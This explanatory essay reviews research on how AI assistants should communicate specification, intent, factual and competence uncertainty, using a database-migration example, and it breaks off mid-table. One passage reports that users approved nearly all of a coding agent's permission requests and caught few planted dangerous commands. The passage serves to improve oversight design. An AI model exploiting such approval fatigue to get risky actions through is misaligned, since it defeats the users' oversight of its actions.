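# Which kinds of uncertainty should an AI assistant communicate to its users?

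## What it means for an assistant to be uncertain and for a user to rely on it

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks that people give it in ordinary language. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and many can also use tools to search the web, edit files and run commands. Their output is sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. An assistant communicates uncertainty by giving the user some sign of how far to rely on its output. The sign may be a percentage, a word like "probably", a highlighted passage, a question, or a refusal to go on.

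Suppose a user tells an assistant to move the team's customer records to a new database this weekend. This short, ordinary instruction leaves room for at least four doubts before the assistant moves any records.

An assistant asked to move a team's customer records to a new database can face four kinds of uncertainty. Specification uncertainty is doubt about what the instructions require, because they leave open something the assistant needs in order to carry them out. For example, they may not say whether to include closed accounts or a few hundred old test entries along with the active customers. Intent uncertainty is doubt about the goals and preferences behind a request. The assistant may not know whether the user cares more about finishing quickly or about keeping the old system running throughout, which would require a different plan. Factual uncertainty is doubt about whether a statement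 about the world is true, either because the assistant lacks the knowledge or because the outcome itself varies. The assistant may not know, for instance, whether the new database accepts the field type that the old records use for phone numbers. Competence uncertainty is doubt about whether the assistant will succeed at the task. Even if it knows all the facts and what the user wants, it could still corrupt a table hours into the job.

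### Confidence as a number

Researchers express doubts like these as probabilities so that they can be exact about them. An assistant with a confidence of 0.8 that the new database accepts the field type puts the chance at four in five. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three possible sources for a measure of confidence: the probabilities the model computes for each word or word fragment as it writes, the figure it gives when asked how sure it is, and its behaviour, meaning how much it hedges and whether it refuses. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes another method: asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. If 95 of 100 answers name the same film director, the confidence is about 95%.

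These signals can disagree, and the user normally sees only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which the model's internal probability for its answer is 0.46, but a reader of its fluent explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

Whether language models have degrees of confidence in the sense that people do is an open question. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that they do, and add that the usual techniques may fail to track such states even if they exist. The question matters a lot to anyone who wants to call an assistant honest. It matters less to a user planning a migration, because a stated probability is useful if claims given that probability turn out to be true that often, whether or not the model has degrees of confidence.

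### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant is calibrated if its claims are right as often as its stated confidence implies, so 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

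A score can have either property without the other. Take three assistants that each answer the same ten questions and each get six right.

| Assistant | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all six | 60% on all four | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on all six | 90% on all four | No: 93% on average, 60% right | 1 |
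| C | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | Yes | 0.71 |

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the case of Assistant A to separate the two ideas. Its user learns that about four answers in ten are wrong, but nothing about which four. Assistant B's confidence numbers are far too high, yet a user who checked its four least confident answers would catch every error. However, a user who reads "90%" is unlikely to check. Assistant C is calibrated in both of its groups (four of five right at 80%, two of five at 40%) and is moderately good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one scores higher in 12, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, which gives 17/24 when each tie counts as half.

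C is also the realistic one. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. That is well above chance, but an assistant in this range that withholds answers to avoid errors also loses many right ones. If C withholds every answer with 40% confidence, its error rate drops from 40% to 20%, but it loses two of its six right answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

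Researchers disagree about whether discrimination or calibration deserves priority. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put discrimination first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because a model that inflates every confidence by the same amount keeps the same score. Each view seems right for a different kind of decision. A user with forty field mappings and time to check ten needs a good ranking and can ignore the absolute numbers. A user deciding whether to run the migration at all has only the estimated chance that it will work, with nothing to rank it against. Calibration therefore probably matters more when a user hands over a whole task than the research on question-answering would suggest.

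Neither property necessarily improves as models become more capable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions and asked for their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration, so buyers cannot look it up there.

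Each of these measures also requires knowing whether the answer was right. One can check the field type in the database's manual, and competence by looking at the finished migration. But whether the test entries should have moved, and whether to choose speed or an uninterrupted service, depend on what the user would have said. One can still define confidence in these cases as the probability that the user would approve the assistant's reading, but someone has to ask the user to find out. This may be part of why so much of the measurement concerns facts.

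### Reliance, overreliance and delegation

Reliance is acting on the assistant's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A user may distrust the assistant and still run its migration script. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output.

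Experiments mostly measure reliance by whether people accept the AI's advice. In the standard design, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this sequence in 20 of them. The first answer helps researchers distinguish people who followed the AI from those who already agreed with it, which they can't do by counting how many final answers match the AI's. Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer avoids this problem, but doesn't show whether they switched to a right answer or a wrong one.

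Delegation means that the user hands the assistant a task and doesn't check each step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it more strictly, as an allocation of tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries and "clarity of intent". By that definition, the Friday instruction is incomplete delegation, because the user has given the assistant authority to move the records without setting the boundaries. The assistant must either ask what they are or choose them itself.

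The standard experiment is also a poor fit for delegation. The definitions of reliance that Raees and Papangelis collected all assume that a person receives advice and makes the final decision. In the database case, the user has no migration of their own to compare with the assistant's, and may simply find the records moved on Monday morning without ever having accepted the result. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar problem for ordinary chat, where influence builds up over many turns and no single turn is the decision. So the experiments are good evidence about how people treat advice, but weaker evidence about how they supervise delegated work.

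### The two acceptance rates

Suppose a display marks uncertain passages in red, and users then accept fewer wrong answers. They may have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just warier of all answers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to report how often users accept right answers and, separately, how often they accept wrong ones. If only the second rate falls, users have become better judges. If both fall together, they may only have become warier.

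Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put this in the terms of signal detection theory, a set of tools for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. They call the acceptance of right advice the hit rate (HR) and the acceptance of wrong advice the false alarm rate (FAR). Two quantities follow, where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

- d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), the person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is 0 when they accept both equally often;
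- c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)], their general reluctance to take advice, which is positive when they tend to refuse it.

Across ten datasets with about 41,000 judgements, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos, people who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 and a response bias (c) of about 0.6, which means these people were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their first opinion.

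*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) shows why a designer needs both rates. In its experiment, 400 people did two kinds of task, including hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. One group saw the advice with the model's less probable words highlighted, and another saw it with a fixed disclaimer asking them to verify it. The rates below cover the cases where the advice contradicted the first answer. d′ and c are calculated from them using Berger and colleagues' formulas.

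| LSAT questions | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice the most, but mostly by making people less willing to take any advice. The drop in accepted right advice and the small gain in telling good advice from bad could both be due to chance. The disclaimer did better on these questions, significantly improving the ratio between the rates of accepting right and wrong advice, but it brought no such gain when people guessed the number of beans in a jar.

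Wariness may still be worthwhile, depending on how often the assistant is right and how much harm its errors do. Suppose the LSAT rates carried over to an assistant that is right nine times in ten when it contradicts the user. Out of 100 such cases, highlighting would lead the user to refuse about thirteen more pieces of good advice and about two more pieces of bad advice. The display would be worthwhile only if accepting bad advice did roughly seven times as much harm as refusing good advice. That is easily true if the bad advice would wipe a customer table, but not if it would only leave a phone number badly formatted. Berger and colleagues describe the opposite situation in one of their datasets, on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. People lost accuracy there by being too sceptical, and accepting more of the AI's advice would have helped.

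### Why the assistant should not communicate everything

An assistant should not report every doubt it has and leave the rest to the user, because people do not have the attention for it. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, used to ask permission before many of its commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of those requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands were presumably safe. Better evidence comes from a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one request that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and people working on a stranger's code may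 take less care than they would with their own, but neither point easily explains the decline within a session.

Hospitals have faced this problem for longer, with prescribing software that warns doctors about drug allergies. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors override more than 90% of the warnings in current systems, and that fatigue with one type of alert may make them less responsive to other types. If the same is true of assistants, communicating one of the four doubts in the database example could make users pay less attention to the others. A user who has clicked past six notes about field types would be less likely to read the question about closed accounts.

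Users' attention seems to vary, though. The same Claude Code users who approved nearly every command rejected 39% of the plans the assistant asked them to approve. Users see plans less often than commands, and a plan contains more for them to have an opinion about.

A message also has to change something. In the rule *Value of Information* (2026) gives for when an assistant should speak, the assistant estimates how much the user's answer would improve the outcome and subtracts the burden of asking. An older work on supervising teams of software agents, *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), separates the value of a piece of information from the value of an alert about it. An alert about important news can be worthless if the user is busy with something that matters more. An alert can also be valuable when it repeats something the user already knows but has forgotten at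 the moment of deciding. On Friday afternoon, a question about whether closed accounts should move takes the user ten seconds to answer and may save a weekend's work. A message at three on Sunday morning that the assistant is 80% sure about a field type reaches a user who is asleep and would have had to look it up anyway.

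## The kinds of uncertainty and whether they can be told apart

An assistant needs some idea of which kind of uncertainty it has before it can decide whether to ask the user or look up the answer. Researchers have classified uncertainty in several ways, and they agree less than their shared terms suggest.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The classical division separates two kinds of uncertainty about facts: aleatoric uncertainty, which is variability that more knowledge would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more knowledge would remove. The time it takes to copy a customer table is aleatoric because it varies from night to night with network traffic, so even an expert can only give a range. Whether the new database accepts the old phone field is epistemic because it is a fixed fact that the assistant may not know. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty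 in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the two types, and it refers to "at least" two, which allows for others.

The division is appealing because it would help developers decide whether to collect more data. More data can reduce the errors that come from a model's ignorance, but collecting it to fix errors that come from variability wastes money.

Researchers define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in ways that contradict each other. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) illustrates this with a learner who has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but doesn't know which. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictions of the remaining hypotheses differ. These two make opposite predictions, so the uncertainty is at its maximum. Another school measures it by how many hypotheses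 remain, and since only two are left out of infinitely many, the uncertainty is close to zero. A third bases it on how much training data the learner has seen near the case in question, which the example doesn't specify.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric, or irreducible, can also depend on which models someone is willing to consider. When someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data they add, but they could reduce it by fitting a curve.

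Kirchhof and colleagues describe a problem in conversation that designers of assistants may find harder to ignore than these statistical disputes. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and doesn't name a country. Given only those words, even complete knowledge of film releases wouldn't settle the answer, so the doubt looks aleatoric, or irreducible. But the assistant can ask which country the user means, which makes the doubt reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't reply, it is irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt a conclusion that two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, reached in 2009, that whether a doubt counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends only on whether somebody intends to reduce it.

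That seems right about the labels, but sorting doubts may still be useful if "reducible" comes with a means of reducing the doubt, such as a question to the user, a search or a better model. Kirchhof and colleagues still keep the classical terms for training, where a developer has to choose which examples a model should learn from next, and ask only that people who use the terms define them. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) similarly find the aleatoric-epistemic pair "insufficiently expressive" for all the quantities researchers want it to cover, and propose starting from the decision at hand.

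### Taxonomies made for assistants

Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, keep the classical pair and add a category for the user's side of the exchange. Their three kinds are easiest to see in their examples:

- Outcome variability: the drive from the southern tip of Manhattan to Columbus Circle takes a different time each day, so a good answer is a range such as 20 to 45 minutes.
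- Model uncertainty: a model trained in 2023 knows nothing about a car released in 2024. It can admit this, estimate from earlier versions of the car, or look it up.
- Prompt ambiguity: a user asks for a car's fuel economy without saying whether they mean city or highway driving. The assistant can give both figures or ask.

One request can contain all three kinds of uncertainty. If a user asks how long it takes to get from New York to London by train, the assistant first has to find out whether they mean London, Ontario, or mistyped "plane", because estimating a flight time is wasted work if they meant Ontario. If they meant a flight to London in England, the assistant may not have the flight times and may have to estimate from the distance. Even with a perfect estimate, wind and airport delays would leave the actual time uncertain.

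Kirchhof and colleagues further divide the uncertainty on the user's side. Task-underspecification is doubt about which task the user has in mind, and context-underspecification is doubt caused by missing details, like the country in the film question. They expect that asking the user will resolve most doubts about the task. Asking works less reliably for missing details, because the user may not know them either. For example, someone who asks an assistant to move "the customer records" may not know that the table contains test entries.

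*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) classifies a language model's uncertainty by what could resolve it. The model can retrieve documents to address document scarcity, reason for longer to address limited capability, or ask the user to address query ambiguity. The paper defines each kind using entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible answers, with the other two sources of uncertainty removed. Limited capability is the entropy that remains when the actual model has both the documents and the clarified question. Document scarcity is the entropy for an ideal model that has the clarified question but no documents. Query ambiguity is the entropy for an ideal model that has the documents but only the original question.

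This is the only one of these schemes that includes competence. It covers only the ability to answer a single question from documents that contain the answer, which is much less than a weekend's migration requires.

All of these authors assume that doubt can be quantified, at least in principle. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) deny this for many of the doubts that matter most to professionals. A doctor can reasonably say that a patient has a 70% chance of a bacterial infection. The same doctor may see a patient who comes often, with vague and changing complaints, and wonder whether to record possible domestic abuse. Delacroix and colleagues call the doubt about infection epistemic, because more information could resolve it. The doubt about the record is partly hermeneutic, meaning that people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different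 ways, and partly ethical, because the relevant values are unsettled. They propose that an assistant respond to such cases by prompting further inquiry, for example by suggesting that the doctor give the patient more time to talk. They also propose that professional communities work out the wording of these prompts together.

An assistant could still estimate the probability that this doctor, after reflection, would decide to record the suspicion. It may need exactly that estimate if it has to act alone, but a doctor who is trying to decide gains little from a forecast of their own decision. The objection is therefore serious when the assistant advises, but less so when the user has handed over the decision. Delacroix and colleagues also warn that regularly receiving percentages could erode professional judgement over time, but they offer no data on this.

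Kejriwal (2026), in *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*, instead classifies uncertainty by whether a human or a machine has it and whether they express it. This is useful for studying how people misread an assistant's hedges, but it puts a doubt about closed accounts in the same category as a doubt about field types.

### Where the names clash

These works give some words different meanings, most confusingly "intent". Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, use it for a fully specified input, meaning the complete question of which the user typed only a part. In ordinary English, and in the term "intent uncertainty", it means a goal. Suppose the user specifies exactly which records to move, by which date and in which format. Vashurin and colleagues would count no uncertainty about intent, because the input is complete,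 but the assistant may still not know whether the user would rather finish early or keep the old system running.

"Aleatoric" is almost as ambiguous. Prabhudesai and colleagues use it for variation in the world, like traffic. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses it for ambiguity in a question, which the user can often clear up in seconds by replying.

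"Outcome variability" and "output variability" are easy to confuse. The drive across Manhattan has outcome variability: each trip has one true travel time, and nobody can know it in advance. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses "output variability" for requests with several right answers, such as "name an animal that lives in the desert". A model may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and lizards, but this isn't really doubt, and the user needs no warning about it. It matters mainly because many confidence scores count it as doubt.

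The table shows where each scheme puts the four kinds. A dash means that the scheme has no category for that kind.

| Scheme | Factual | Specification | Intent (goals) | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical pair | Aleatoric and epistemic | Either, depending on the author | – | Partly epistemic |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Outcome variability, model uncertainty | Prompt ambiguity | – | – |
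| Kirchhof and colleagues | Lack of knowledge | Context-underspecification | Partly task-underspecification | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Document scarcity | Query ambiguity | – | Limited capability, for one question |
| Delacroix and colleagues | Epistemic | – | Partly hermeneutic and ethical | – |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Residual aleatoric, epistemic | Specification | – | – |
| Goloburda and colleagues | Knowledge uncertainty | Input ambiguity | – | – |
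| Nan and colleagues | Knowledge gaps | Question ambiguity | – | – |

Nearly every scheme covers uncertainty about facts and incomplete questions, but the two columns on the right, for goals and long tasks, are mostly empty. This is probably because uncertainty about goals and long tasks is harder to test. Researchers can make a question ambiguous by deleting a few words, but they have no equally easy method for the other two. The gap is a problem for anyone designing an assistant that works unsupervised, since a user who is away can't restate their priorities or notice that the job is failing.

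### Splitting one prediction into three terms

Vashurin and colleagues show that the expected loss of a single prediction is the exact sum of three terms, and that a different action reduces or avoids each one.

Suppose a user asks on Friday whether the backup will finish before midnight. The company runs two backups. The small one finishes in time on nine Fridays in ten, and the large one on one Friday in ten. The user hasn't said which one they mean, and they are equally likely to mean either. The assistant replies that the chance is 70%.

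The text of the question is x, and z is one of its possible complete versions, here "the small backup" or "the large backup". For each z, the outcome y has a true distribution p_z, which is 0.9/0.1 for the small backup and 0.1/0.9 for the large one. Averaging over the two readings gives p = 0.5/0.5, the best possible forecast for someone who has only seen the user's words. The assistant's forecast q is 0.7/0.3.

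To measure how bad a forecast is, use the logarithmic loss: if y happens, the loss is −log₂ q(y), in bits. An outcome to which the forecast gave a probability of 1 costs nothing, one that it gave 0.5 costs one bit, and one that it gave 0.01 costs about 6.6. The expected loss is then

L = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) splits this into two parts:

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the entropy of p, and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So H(p) is the loss of the best possible forecast from the user's words alone, and KL(p‖q) is the extra loss that comes from the assistant's forecast being worse than that.

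The step that brings in the user is to split H(p) again. Take the divergence of each p_z from p and average it over the readings:

average KL(p_z‖p) = −average H(p_z) − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) = H(p) − average H(p_z).

The first equality holds because the average of the p_z is p itself. Rearranging and substituting gives the full result:

L = average H(p_z) + average KL(p_z‖p) + KL(p‖q).

| Term | In the example | Bits | Action |
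|---|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric: average H(p_z) | Each backup sometimes surprises everyone | 0.469 | Abstain |
| Specification: average KL(p_z‖p) | The user didn't say which backup | 0.531 | Clarify |
| Epistemic: KL(p‖q) | The assistant said 70% when 50% was right | 0.126 | Improve the predictor |
| Total | | 1.126 | |

The specification term is the most useful of the three because the assistant can use it to estimate how much a clarifying question would help before asking it. If the assistant learns which backup the user means, the loss of the best possible forecast drops from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. If both backups were equally likely to finish on time, the term would be zero, and the assistant should answer without asking, however ambiguous the wording.

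The same split works for any proper scoring rule, a loss that a forecaster minimizes on average by stating the true probabilities. It also works for error rates, which are easier to interpret. Someone who must say yes or no without knowing which backup the user means is wrong 50% of the time, and someone who knows is wrong 10% of the time, so the specification term is 40 percentage points and the residual term is 10. The epistemic term is zero because, at even odds, both answers are equally likely to be wrong. The assistant's inflated 70% therefore harms a user who plans around the number, but not one who only wants a yes or no.

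Some of the recommended actions need qualifying. Vashurin and colleagues write that abstaining is the only way to avoid the residual aleatoric risk. This is true when risk is measured by the loss, but a user who wants to plan an evening is helped more by "It finishes in time on nine Fridays in ten," which is close to what Prabhudesai and colleagues recommend for outcome variability. Searching also doesn't fit under a single action. In the formal setup, the epistemic term is what a better predictor could remove with the same input, whereas a search adds to the input. A search can also remove the specification term without asking the user, as when an assistant checks the calendar and finds that only the large backup runs on Fridays.

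The decomposition also assumes that clarifying a question leaves the set of possible answers unchanged, since otherwise one couldn't compare the losses before and after. "Will it finish by midnight?" has the same two possible answers whichever backup the user means. But clarifying an instruction such as "Move the customer records" changes what counts as doing it right.

More importantly for delegation, none of the three terms represents the chance that the assistant completes a long task, so an agent has to estimate that chance some other way. The formula scores one forecast of one outcome. We could let y be "the migration succeeds", but the terms would then describe the quality of the assistant's forecast. The chance of failure would be spread among them, and clarifying, abstaining and forecasting better would not make the assistant more able to do the job.

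### Measuring the terms

Unlike us in the backup example, an assistant doesn't know the true odds. Suppose the answer to a certain question turns out to be "yes" half the time. The question may be complete and the outcome a coin toss, or each user may have one of two precise questions in mind, each with a definite answer. Pairs of questions and outcomes look the same in both cases, however many we collect, so separating the residual and specification terms requires some idea, from outside those data, of what users might have meant.

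Vashurin and colleagues have another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write five possible clarifications of each text question. Several smaller models then answer each clarified version ten times. Variation in a single model's answers between clarifications counts towards the specification term, variation within a clarification counts as residual aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the models counts as epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of four models produces 200 answers per question, which is a lot of computation for deciding whether to ask the user something.

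They tested the scores on two sets of text questions. CoQAR-U pairs each question with a passage, and in half of the cases the researchers deleted the key information from the passage. AmbigQA contains real search queries, some with one reading and some with several. The table gives the range of AUROC across three model ensembles. The last column covers errors on the well-specified questions from both sets.

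| Score | Finds damaged passages (CoQAR-U) | Finds ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | Finds wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Total uncertainty, without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.75–0.84 |

The results broadly match the theory. The specification term is the best of the three at finding incomplete inputs, and the other two are mostly close to chance. On AmbigQA the ordinary total is useless for finding them, so the clarifications do provide information that the total lacks. Similar tests with partly masked images and spoken passages also favoured the specification term.

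The 0.78 is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary total does almost as well on CoQAR-U without any clarifications. CoQAR-U questions are also intact, and only part of a document is missing. Liu and colleagues would call that document scarcity and have the assistant search. AmbigQA is much closer to a user leaving something out of a request. The AUROC there is 0.60 to 0.67, so the score ranks an ambiguous question above a clear one about two times in three at best. An assistant that relied on it would ask many unnecessary questions and miss many necessary ones.

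The last column shows a more serious problem. The answer to a clear factual question doesn't vary, so the true residual aleatoric term should be close to zero and errors should come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Yet the residual score was better at finding errors than the epistemic score in all six comparisons. This is likely because the estimation method treats each model in the ensemble as a candidate for the truth. When a model spreads its probability over four possible dates because it lacks the right one, the method counts that spread as real variation in the date. If four models have the same gap and give the same probabilities, their disagreement is zero and so is the epistemic estimate. An assistant that followed the theory's advice literally would therefore abstain on questions that a quick search could settle.

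Aleatoric and epistemic estimates have long been hard to separate. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the two as "almost perfectly correlated", with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They cite Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024). That paper, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested image classifiers, not language models. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it found correlations from 0.78 to 0.99 for all twelve methods that allow the split. The two estimates tended to rise and fall together, so an engineer would learn little more from both than from one.

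Some of that overlap is real, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in the training data and a model has also had less training on images like them. But Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. They also got the correlation down to 0.15 by pairing an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with an unrelated detector that they had trained specifically on corrupted images. The detector lost its advantage over other methods when the corruption became somewhat more severe. At least for images, then, tools built for each kind of uncertainty can separate them, and the failure comes mainly from formulas that try to extract both from the same set of predictions.

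### Single scores and repeated answers

Most assistants will not generate 200 answers per question, so it matters what confidence scores that need less computation can detect. To find out, Goloburda and colleagues built a dataset of 539 triplets of questions on matching topics. One question in each triplet has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. People checked and often rewrote the questions. The researchers then applied some twenty confidence scores to the answers of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

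The scores worked best when the only problem was lack of knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues tested them by discarding the least confident answers first and measuring how quickly the remaining ones improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is the best possible order. One score, semantic density, measures how much probability the model gives to answers close in meaning to its main answer. With Google's Gemma model, it reached 0.59 on single-answer questions, 0.40 on questions with several right answers, and 0.32 when all three types were mixed. Other scores did better on the mixture, but none was best throughout, and a designer has to choose one before knowing what users will ask.

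The usual way of scoring uncertainty explains part of the drop. If a question has N equally good answers and the model knows them all, it gives each a probability of 1/N, and the score is log N. If the question asks for a desert animal and the model knows sixteen, the score is four bits, even though any of the sixteen would be correct. Ambiguous questions often cause the opposite error. The model settles on one reading, gives the same answer every time and looks certain. The three models asked for clarification on 3.5%, 0.0% and 0.7% of the ambiguous questions. The instructions demanded only a short answer, so those rates are weak evidence of what the models would do if they were free to ask, but they do show that a model can score as confident on a question that has no answer as worded.

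Asking a model why it is unsure also worked poorly with the models that Liu and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Their benchmark has 650 cases in which a model lacks a document, lacks the ability to answer, or faces an ambiguous question. They attributed a case to lack of ability if a model failed even with the right documents, and to missing documents if it succeeded with them but failed after some were removed. They created most of the ambiguous cases by having GPT-4o rewrite clear questions to make them vague.

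When the researchers told the models to choose between searching, reasoning further and asking the user, the models chose correctly in 41% to 55% of cases. Always asking the user would have scored 38%, and some models came close to doing that. Llama 3 70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its ability. GPT-4o was less extreme, at 76%, 19% and 20%. In one example, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, the search has returned a page about London, and the model asks whether the user meant London. Newer models may well do better, but it is still worth checking them for this error, because an assistant that mistakes its own limits for ambiguity in the request will bother the user with questions whose answers don't help.

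Liu and colleagues improved the results by having the model write down its follow-up question before deciding who should answer it. If the follow-up only rephrases the original request, the model probably hasn't understood the task and should reason further. Otherwise, they give the model an invented answer to the follow-up and ask for a different one. "Which city do you mean?" has many possible answers, so a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", and the assistant should ask the user. If the model can only repeat the invented answer, the follow-up probably concerns a fact and the assistant should search. With this method, GPT-4o chose correctly 61% of the time, up from 49%, and the six models rose to between 50% and 61%. Four wrong choices in ten is still a lot, but the method also produces the question that the assistant would need to ask anyway.

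Another approach is to sample several answers and look at how they differ. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried this by asking GPT-3.5 questions about vehicles that called for numerical answers. The probability of the most likely answer couldn't distinguish the kinds of uncertainty, but the distribution of many answers was more informative. When a question about cargo space didn't say whether the rear seats were up or down, the answers often formed two peaks. The distribution was flat for a fictional car, roughly bell-shaped for delivery times, and had one sharp peak for a well-documented length. The study used only four question templates, so it is more an illustration than a test, and most answers that people want from an assistant are not numbers.

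Nan and colleagues extended the idea to text. They collected ten answers to each question, kept the questions on which the answers varied a lot, and used another model to identify the cause of the variation. For "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", some answers gave Arthur Meighen, who took office in July, and others gave Robert Borden, who served until July. Both answers were historically correct but interpreted "in 1920" differently. But when the answers varied on whether a torch battery stores chemical or electrical energy, the variation suggested a gap in the model's knowledge of physics.

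The true causes were unknown, so Nan and colleagues checked these labels indirectly, by clarifying every question and measuring how much the disagreement shrank. With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on AmbigQA, it fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous, 28% for those labelled as both and 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. This is the expected order, and it was the same for GPT-3.5 and on a second dataset. But the differences are modest. If the labels were accurate, the questions labelled as knowledge gaps were already clear, and clarifying them should have done very little. When the small Llama model diagnosed its own answers, the figures were 28%, 23% and 21%, so its labels barely separated the kinds of uncertainty.

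The diagnoses of missing knowledge were more useful. On physics questions where GPT-4o was very unsure, Nan and colleagues had the second model name the missing concept, searched the web for an explanation and added it before the question. Accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. They then manually reviewed 40 hard physics and chemistry questions to see why the extra knowledge sometimes failed to help. The model still got 23 wrong, usually because of errors in logic or multi-step calculations. The labelling scheme had no category for these errors, which the model made even with a clear question and the right fact.

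## Deciding whether to ask, look up, warn or say nothing

An assistant that can't reliably name its doubts can still handle many of them well, because the right response depends mostly on who can resolve the doubt. If the assistant can, it should generally look up the answer. If only the user can, it should ask. If neither can, it should warn the user when knowing about the doubt would change what they do, and otherwise say nothing. The doubts in the database migration call for different responses.

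| Doubt | Can the assistant remove it? | Can the user remove it? | Would it change what the user does? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new database accept the old phone field? | Yes, from the manual | – | – | Look it up |
| Should closed accounts move? | Only if an earlier message or a policy covers it | Yes, in ten seconds | – | Ask |
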